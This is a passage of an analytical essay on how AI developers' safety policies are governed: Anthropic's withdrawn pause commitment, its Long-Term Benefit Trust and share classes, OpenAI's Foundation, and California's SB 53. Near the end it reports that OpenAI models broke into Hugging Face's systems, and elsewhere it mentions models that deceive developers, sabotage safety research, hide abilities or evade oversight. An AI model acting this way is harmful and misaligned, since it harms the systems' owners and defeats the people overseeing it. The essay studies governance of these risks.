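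The evidence therefore supports the critics on what Anthropic led people to believe, and Karnofsky on what it was formally free to do. It is much less certain how much people gave up because of that belief. Where they did rely on it, the withdrawal is another case of Kydland and Prescott's time-inconsistency problem.

### Honesty and trust

Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite rather negatively. They feared that without the pause commitment Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the commitment would have brought heavy public scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a credible warning to the world. They didn't expect a Risk Report with an alarming conclusion to have the same effect.

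They became more positive after studying the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later invoked the competitor clause, but it would then have been tempted to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They preferred that Anthropic admit it would not keep the promise and offer more transparency in return, as it did. They were also less worried than other critics because they had never thought a pause likely.

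They still wanted Anthropic to commit to more, such as minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of capability. Neither would depend on competitors or cost very much. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. They worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

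thezvi also thinks it was better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later. He does not think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, but he thinks a company that breaks a promise should lose some trust even if breaking it was right. Public anger was the only penalty for abandoning the RSP, so he objects when Karnofsky treats people's expectation of firm commitments as a further reason not to make any. He now regards Anthropic's pledges as statements of intent and wants the company to stop calling them commitments.

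He also sees a pattern, because many people had understood from Anthropic's staff that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and when it did, they heard that it had never strictly promised not to. He expects Anthropic to keep releasing models almost regardless of what safeguards are available, but has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever accepts a long and costly pause.

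He goes too far when he writes that Anthropic will now cross thresholds first unless others explicitly commit to holding back, because Anthropic has also promised to delay when it has a clear lead. But that promise is narrow, and Anthropic decides whether it has such a lead.

The disagreement between thezvi and the GovAI researchers depends partly on what the old promise achieved. If its only use was to cause a pause, and a pause was always unlikely, then Anthropic gave up little and became somewhat more honest. But the promise also put pressure on teams to finish safeguards before a launch. Anthropic counts that pressure among the RSP's successes and hopes that public goals will reproduce it. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the transparency but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without any single moment that prompts a response. A threshold with a fixed consequence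 provides that moment, even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

### The April clarifications

Anthropic issued version 3.1 on 2 April 2026, five weeks after the rewrite. The company said that readers had found two passages unclear and that its corrections did not significantly change the substance.

In version 3.0, Anthropic had set the threshold for automating research at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is a harder test because doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress.

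It gave the example of a normal year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their methods 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years would give a gain of 81 times (9 × 9), so a model that doubled the rate of progress would help to produce an 81-fold gain in one year.

Anthropic added that its models would also reach the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Under the old AI R&D-4 threshold, special duties began when a model could replace one entry-level researcher.

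The other clarification was that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the RSP does not require it. Anthropic acknowledged that it already had this freedom under version 3.0. The clarification corrects any impression that Anthropic had decided never to pause, but it does not restore a duty to pause. It also leaves open whether Anthropic would stop if it could no longer maintain even the ASL-3 protections it still promises unilaterally, a question Williams and Freund had raised about the new policy.

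## 2025 to 2026: which boards, trusts and shareholders can hold a company to its policy

Anthropic's board approved the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so the directors could have kept the pause commitment by voting against it. Whether directors vote that way depends partly on who can replace them. Identifying who can hold a company to its policy means asking who can amend the policy, who can block a release or a training run, and who can remove the people who hold either power.

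### The Trust's special share

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law lets directors give up profit for safety but doesn't require it. If ordinary stockholders elect the directors, they may vote out those who give up too much profit.

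When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round, it amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only its new Long-Term Benefit Trust may hold, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The stock earns nothing. It lets the trustees elect a share of the board that was to grow in stages, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

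The Trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. That date comes from an anonymous blog post, Parallax's *The Trust*. If it is right, the Trust's appointees were still a minority when the pause commitment ended seven weeks earlier, so the board approved the withdrawal before it had the majority that Anthropic had designed to resist commercial pressure.

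Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now elect their own successors. There are meant to be five, none with a financial interest in the company. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is also a trustee. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*). These trustees have reputations of their own and don't need Anthropic's approval. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Bernanke knows how an independent institution behaves under pressure, but he would need someone else to tell him whether a capability test was any good.

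### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has always had a failsafe that allows others to change it, but for years the public did not know the failsafe's terms. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

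Later evidence about the old terms is mixed. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), a machine-compiled reference, says that an amendment before November 2025 needed either 75 per cent of a defined part of the voting power or majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reads the charter as protecting the Trust for as long as Class T stock existed, and as letting only the Trust end that stock, though it adds that this reading "seems crazy". The two accounts may describe different documents or dates, so neither reliably shows how secure the Trust was in its early years.

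Anthropic set out new terms when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before a listing, is dated 26 October 2026 and describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Financial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
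| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, so Class A shares carry 49.9 per cent at most, however many the public buys. The seven founders decide how to cast the Class F vote, with one vote each. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore decide the result. Those four would win even if the other three founders and every outside investor voted their own shares against them.

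If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic restore its pause commitment, the proposal would fail unless four founders supported it. A proposal to abolish the remaining safeguards would also fail without their support. The arrangement protects the safety policy from impatient investors, but it gives safety-minded investors no way to enforce it.

On a board of seven, the Trust would choose the four Class T directors and the founders' vote would decide the other three. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them with others who would.

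According to thezvi, however, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. This is presumably one of the limited matters on which holders of Class E stock can vote. Employees hold that stock almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most influence. They may care more than most about Anthropic's mission, but they may still side with the founders, as OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive after the board dismissed him in November 2023.

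Without this failsafe, nobody could correct the five trustees, who choose their own successors, if they made a serious mistake or lost interest in the mission. However, the people who can correct them include managers the trustees are supposed to check, since two of the seven founders are the chief executive and the president. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This weakens their financial motive to overrule the Trust, but not the more ordinary motive of believing they are right.

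Once most of Anthropic's founders have left, the Class F share and Class E both end. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board then divides into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The Trust would then be the strongest body in the company. thezvi expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic anticipates the most dangerous advances in AI. If so, the most important decisions will already have been made by the time the trustees have the fewest rivals for control.

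### When the Trust can block a release

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, ordinarily decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. Version 3.4 of the RSP, in force since July 2026, requires them to send their decision to the board and the Trust promptly after approving the report. Under earlier versions, the trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic released it. Risk Reports do not accompany each new model, so the trustees may now read about a decision after it has taken effect. They also get regular briefings, but these may not cover a release in time.

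The exception is that both the board and the Trust must approve a report in which marginal risk plays "a major role". This gives the trustees a veto in the type of case where a company is most tempted to excuse itself.

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a model with weak safeguards, the case for release rests mainly on what competitors have done, and the Trust refuses. Management could revise the report to rely less on competitors' actions, perhaps by stressing the model's benefits. If marginal risk then played only a supporting part in the argument, the two executives could approve the report without the Trust's approval. The policy doesn't say who decides whether marginal risk plays a major part, but it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

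Alternatively, the chief executive and the officer could propose deleting the approval requirement from the policy. The board would have to consult the Trust before voting, but would not need its consent. The trustees elect most of the board, so they could remove directors who voted for the deletion, or threaten to. The founders and employees could then overrule the Trust. The trustees would see every step, and most steps would be embarrassing, which is a real deterrent. Outsiders would see less, because Anthropic may publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect.

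The strength of the veto therefore depends on whether the trustees are willing to use their other power, which is to replace directors. A trustee who objects to a release but will not replace a director over it can do little more than delay management.

### Reviewers and staff as sources of information

Trustees who depend on management for their information will find it hard to disagree with management. Anthropic partly addressed this in version 3.2 of the RSP, on 29 April 2026. The Trust can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The same version made the briefings mandatory. Management proposed these changes two months after withdrawing the pause commitment, so it can also use its revision power to strengthen a policy.

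An organisation that reviews Anthropic's report may have no financial interest in the company, and its staff on the project may have no family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Its income and reputation should not depend entirely on work for companies like Anthropic. Reviewers see the whole report except what the law requires Anthropic to withhold, although if there are several reviewers, each may see a different part. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days and cannot stop them from criticising it, as long as they leave out confidential information.

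Anthropic doesn't have to wait for them, though. It hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but has not promised this. A review requested after a release could embarrass the company and improve the next report, without affecting the model already in use. The trustees may also ask for a private review, and the public might never learn its findings.

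METR reviewed a Risk Report and questioned Anthropic's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, according to a summary by thezvi. That agreement is reassuring about the models the report covered, but the doubts about method matter more for later models. While models are far from dangerous, a weak method will usually find low risk just as a strong one would, but it starts to mislead as the margin of safety shrinks. A trustee without technical training could ask whether the next report would still reach its conclusion if METR's objections were correct.

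The board also learns of problems from staff. Employees who report a suspected breach of the RSP can choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the employee from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

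Anthropic released an updated policy on such reports internally in February 2026 and published it in March. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. An employee who notices a skipped test but is unsure whether the rules required it is more likely to ask a question than to accuse a colleague.

The promised updates go to the board, not the Trust, so trustees would hear of a complaint through the directors or a briefing. More broadly, a noncompliance channel can enforce only what the policy requires. Version 3.0 replaced many requirements with goals and recommendations, so an employee who thinks a model should not be released may find no rule that the release would break. The yearly outside review of compliance is similarly limited because it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results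 were safe.

The number of employees who can judge the full evidence has fallen too. Until July 2026 the policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to read the unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.4 guarantees that access to at least 200 people and gives the rest a minimally redacted version. The company had about 5,300 employees in September, a figure thezvi found in the S-1, so 200 people are just under 4 per cent of staff. Anthropic explained that some information relevant to risk was highly sensitive and that the company was growing. Tighter access protects secrets from spies, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice that a redaction hides something important, and the policy relies on them to notice.

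### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, according to *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the company. A listing brings in many new owners who may care only about returns, so the warnings they received beforehand matter.

Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this hurt the share price in the near term. That makes a future pause easier to defend, because shareholders cannot claim they were promised the opposite. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Investors have therefore accepted both risks, and the filing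 gives them little basis for complaining if Anthropic stops or if it carries on unprepared.

thezvi thinks the S-1 plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would slow the pace of AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort. This agrees with version 3.0 of the RSP. A prospectus is also a poor place to look for heroism, since lawyers write it to prevent lawsuits.

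Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent committee on nominations and governance. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. It also formed a board committee on safety and risk, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Both are non-executive directors, but neither made his career in AI safety.

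### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation then owned about 26 per cent of the Group, and Microsoft owned about 27 per cent. Unlike Anthropic's Trust, which elects a majority of that company's board, the Foundation has the sole right to appoint all of the Group's directors. It can also remove them at any time, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake.

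OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the change, since both supervise charities in their states. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the conditions on which she agreed not to object, and OpenAI gave similar undertakings to California in a memorandum. The Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. On paper, this is a stricter duty than that of Anthropic's directors, who have to balance mission and stockholders' financial interests.

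The conditions also protect the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, not the business. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the model is within the limits of OpenAI's own framework. Anthropic's Trust has a narrower veto, which applies only when marginal risk plays a major role. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the Group's board meetings as a non-member. Jennings also required advance notice of significant changes to the Group's governance.

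Day-to-day decisions under the Preparedness Framework still follow the April 2025 arrangement, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. The leaders can also approve changes to the framework, so they can loosen a threshold without the committee's consent. The committee could still halt a release that the looser threshold allowed, which makes it one of the few bodies that keep their power when a company revises its policy.

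The weak point is that the Foundation and the Group began with almost the same directors, including Altman, the chief executive whom they supervise. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the Group's board, and Kolter counted as one of them. A director who votes for a decision on the Group's board is unlikely to oppose it on the Foundation's. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, so the two attorneys general are the only outsiders in a position to discipline them.

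### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have no comparable trust or foundation. Google DeepMind sends its plans for dealing with dangerous models to councils of Google employees. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is above these councils, and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes through special shares. Mark Zuckerberg has the same kind of control at Meta. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times.

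At these companies, management has to follow a safety framework only as long as one or two people want it to. Ordinary shareholders have raised a different subject, child safety, at Meta's annual meetings, but they were outvoted. Meta resisted them for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter. This suggests that a founder with a majority of the votes has more to fear from a court than from an annual meeting. Such control could also favour safety, because Zuckerberg could keep a dangerous model off the market for a year and no investor could remove him for it.

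### Does an unused power do anything?

Cases of these bodies blocking or reversing a decision are hard to find. OpenAI's old board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but he was reinstated within five days. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether his committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, citing confidentiality. No public account describes Anthropic's Trust refusing a report or removing a director.

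Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave this as an example of a sacrifice by the company in a reply to the campaigner Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprinted. He estimated that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months. He presented the delay as the company's own decision, so it shows that management can restrain itself but is little evidence of whether the Trust could make it do so.

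Defenders of these bodies can reply that a good deterrent can work without visible evidence. Managers who expect the trustees to refuse a report will fix the model first, so nobody will see a refusal. Lohmann's central banker similarly accommodates the government in a crisis because it could otherwise override his decision, so the government does not need to use that power.

The absence of a public veto is strong evidence that trustees are passive only if disagreements would normally become public, and at both companies most would not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks a group of trustees is equally likely to be vigilant or passive. Passive trustees never refuse anything, while vigilant ones usually get their way in private and have a 10 per cent chance each year of refusing something publicly. Two years without a public refusal are certain with passive trustees and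 have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with vigilant ones. The observer should then lower the estimated chance that the trustees are vigilant from 50 per cent to 0.81 / 1.81, or about 45 per cent. If vigilant trustees had a 50 per cent chance of a public refusal each year, the same two years would lower the estimate to 20 per cent.

Much of the other evidence favours the sceptics. Withdrawing the pause commitment was the largest change Anthropic had made to its policy. It required the board's approval, and the board approved it. The directors may have been persuaded by the arguments, which had some merit. But appointees also tend to share the outlook of those who chose them, get their facts from the managers they supervise, and know what happened to the directors who opposed Altman.

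Directors may also underrate their legal freedom, and so fail to use powers they have. A commenter on the forum version of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that the board of a public benefit corporation could dismiss its chief executive and win in court, even if it expected shareholders to lose heavily, as long as it had considered their interests through a reasonable process. The commenter doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice, because a remark attributed to Anthropic's general counsel suggested that the company saw the law differently.

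The best example of an unused power changing a company's decision comes from outside these boards. In December 2024 OpenAI planned a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control of the business. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it made after discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Neither attorney general had gone to court to block the plan, but OpenAI knew they could, and it could not appoint, dismiss or outvote them.

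## 2025 to 2026: laws that govern how a safety policy may be changed

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could influence OpenAI's restructuring because a charity controlled the company. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has covered large AI developers, including those that no charity controls. It requires each developer to follow its own published safety framework and explain material changes to it. The developer still chooses what the framework contains and may lawfully replace a strict one with a weak one.

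Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more ambitious bill, and then convened a working group to propose a different approach, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recounts. Amendments then softened SB 53. According to the committee, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of models that developers use internally confidential. Anthropic supported the bill, and Dario Amodei later wrote, in a reply to Nathan Calvin reprinted by thezvi, that the company had argued for a stronger version.

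### What California requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's public database of AI laws, reproduces the statute. The statute's main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

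Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses internally. The developer must describe its approach to each subject but may choose that approach itself. The legislature set no capability threshold, minimum safeguard or duty to pause.

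The California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that people could get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic used much the same test in its first RSP, when it refused to count rivals' models as part of its baseline. A developer in California therefore can't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives out the same dangerous instructions, though it can still write a competitor clause into its framework.

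The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute doesn't define "material modification", so the developer is the first to decide which changes count. The statute also doesn't require the justification to list every change. Researchers have examined this gap by comparing versions of the frameworks.

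Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. An official finding that a company broke its safety promises would probably hurt it more than the fine.

The attorney general can also act against a developer that makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it has followed its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, but the statute has no such exemption for a developer that fails to follow its framework.

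SB 53 therefore deters some of the four ways out of a commitment more than others. Breach now carries a legal penalty, and the attorney general can challenge a loose reading in court. An exit clause remains available to any developer that has written one into its framework. A developer that revises its policy must publish an explanation, but the law doesn't require the explanation to be a good one.

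### What staff may report

Under OpenAI's past exit agreements, departing staff could lose their equity if they criticised the company. SB 53 prohibits contracts and policies that stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It also prohibits retaliation. If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

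A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Its officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except those that accuse them personally.

These protections cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff still have California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53's protections do not cover disclosures to journalists. The protections are also better suited to reporting breaches of a framework than revisions to it. An employee who learns that the board is about to weaken the framework has no violation to report, because the change is legal. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public, which may be difficult to show before anyone has tested the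 model with weaker safeguards.

### A hypothetical revision

Suppose an invented developer called Larch has promised in its framework not to release any model above its cyberattack threshold until an outside laboratory has tested the safeguards for six weeks. On 15 February 2027, Larch finds that its new model is above the threshold. The outside tests would last until 29 March, but Larch wants to release the model on 2 March, ahead of a rival.

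If Larch releases the model under its current framework, it breaches that framework and risks a penalty of up to $1 million. It can avoid this by changing the framework first. On Monday 1 March its board approves a new version that requires outside tests only "where practicable" and takes effect immediately. Larch releases the model the next day.

With the release, Larch must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A careful reader would notice that no outside laboratory tested the safeguards, although the framework on Larch's website still requires such testing, and might reasonably suspect a breach.

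Larch publishes the new version and its justification on 31 March, the last day allowed. It explains that people defending computer networks needed the model quickly. By then, customers have had the model for 29 days, and the six weeks of testing would have ended two days earlier. If the explanation is honest, the attorney general cannot reject it for being unpersuasive.

The attorney general might still argue that Larch must follow the framework it has published, so the old version was binding until 31 March. Larch would reply that the legislature gave developers 30 days to publish a modification after making it, which implies that the modification can take effect before it is published. Larch's reading seems closer to the wording, though a court might prefer the other. Under either reading, Larch could not safely tell customers in March that it was complying with the framework on its website.

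The same law could help a developer that wanted to bind itself. A framework must describe how the developer updates it, and the developer must comply with its framework. If Larch had promised 60 days' public notice before weakening any safeguard, that promise would have been enforceable and the change on 1 March would have been a breach. If the notice rule had also covered its own removal, Larch would have had to give 60 days' notice before removing it.

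### Europe, New York and Illinois

Larch would have to tell European regulators about the change before California's deadline for publishing it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the Code must assess its framework at least once a year and keep a changelog of how and why it changed. It must also send updates within five business days to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The AI Office would therefore have Larch's new version by 8 March, which is still after the release.

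In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both Californian and European requirements, OpenAI promises to keep the framework "state-of-the-art". That standard could limit weakening in a way that California's law does not, because a developer would struggle to meet it if its safeguards fell well behind its peers'. But the standard might also fall if every developer weakened its safeguards together. OpenAI also promises to write a remediation plan if it finds in its yearly assessment that it has not followed the Code.

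OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its legal framework covers "harmful manipulation", including interference in elections. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The legal framework sets no risk tiers for manipulation, so it has no manipulation threshold that could delay a model.

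New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. Audits address a weakness in California's approach, since a published framework does not prove that a company ran the tests it describes. But an auditor who checks a company against its current framework would not object if the company had weakened that framework a month earlier.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from a Washington research institute, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. This helps explain why legislators let companies keep the power to revise their safety policies. The laws required a kind of document that companies already produced and had always been able to rewrite. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) accepts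 that California's law holds developers to their own commitments but argues that transparency is not enough.

### Separate documents for legal duties

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major developer to say how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the framework would cover its legal duties, while the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and could differ from what the law required. It also praised SB 53 for ensuring that commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly later".

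Less than ten weeks later, Anthropic openly withdrew its pause commitment, which was in the voluntary document. If only the Compliance Framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic had no duty to publish a justification for the change, and the attorney general could not have enforced the commitment while it existed.

OpenAI has made a similar division between its Frontier Governance Framework and its Preparedness Framework. The documents differ most on models that a company uses internally.

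| Document | Status | Treatment of internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP since version 3.0 | Voluntary | Risk Reports include internal models that pose significantly more risk than public ones; a duty to delay in two competitive situations |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Carries legal duties | No binding provisions, according to Calvin |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Voluntary | Safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use at High; safeguards during development at Critical |
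| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Carries legal duties | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models evading oversight |

In an exchange that thezvi reprinted, Calvin, the general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, alleged that Anthropic's Compliance Framework doesn't commit the company to anything on internal use. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, so omitting the subject would break the law, but a loosely worded description might satisfy it.

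OpenAI's legal framework and its Preparedness Framework treat similar abilities differently. The legal framework places a model in the highest cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework is almost the same. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under the legal framework, it promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The legal framework mentions approving continued development when the risk is acceptable, but contains no promise to stop development when it isn't.

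Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping the legal document separate from the safety policy. If every sentence in a safety policy could lead to a penalty, lawyers would advise the company to promise less, and it might drop its experimental goals. OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework partly to advance the science of managing severe risks, and applies it regardless of the law's computing thresholds. A separate legal document also makes it clearer to regulators and staff which duties they can enforce.

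Critics can reply that the separation creates a lower enforceable minimum, because companies advertise their most demanding promises in documents they can rewrite freely and give the state a document that commits them to less. OpenAI's texts support this criticism in the case of internal use. The difference matters because a developer may use its most capable model for months before releasing it, as Anthropic did with its Mythos-class models in 2026.

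The law still applies to the voluntary policies to some extent. A company that lied about following one could be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The attorney general might also argue that a voluntary policy is a "frontier AI framework", since the statute defines one as documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks. OpenAI gives that argument some support by writing that its two frameworks "together" describe its practices, and by referring readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of its deployment decisions.

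### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as its first with High capability in cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required at this level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to address models that deceive their developers, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. OpenAI disputed the allegation.

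OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only when a model had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests had not found that ability, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model.

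Calvin did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work, so OpenAI couldn't prove that the new model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Midas also argued that the company should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

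This dispute is about a loose reading of OpenAI's framework, and it shows how much the timing of a revision matters. If OpenAI had added the autonomy condition to the framework before the release, critics would have had little to dispute. Because it explained the condition in a safety report instead, they can say that it changed the rule while applying it. If the original wording really was ambiguous, OpenAI could claim good faith in answering a charge of making misleading statements, but the ambiguity would not necessarily excuse a failure to follow the framework.

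It was also unclear which document bound OpenAI. Nolan's February article described the company's safety commitments as legally binding under SB 53. In July, however, Nolan (2026) called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. If the Frontier Governance Framework was the only document with legal force in February, Midas would have had to find a breach of that document instead.

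Johnston repeated the charge in July, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident makes OpenAI's later compliance harder to defend, but it involved newer models, so it doesn't prove what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

SB 53 makes a breach punishable, but only the attorney general, an elected official, can bring a case. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Nolan's July account of the renewed complaint mentions no enforcement action.

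### Federal pre-emption

Congress could remove even these duties. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it.

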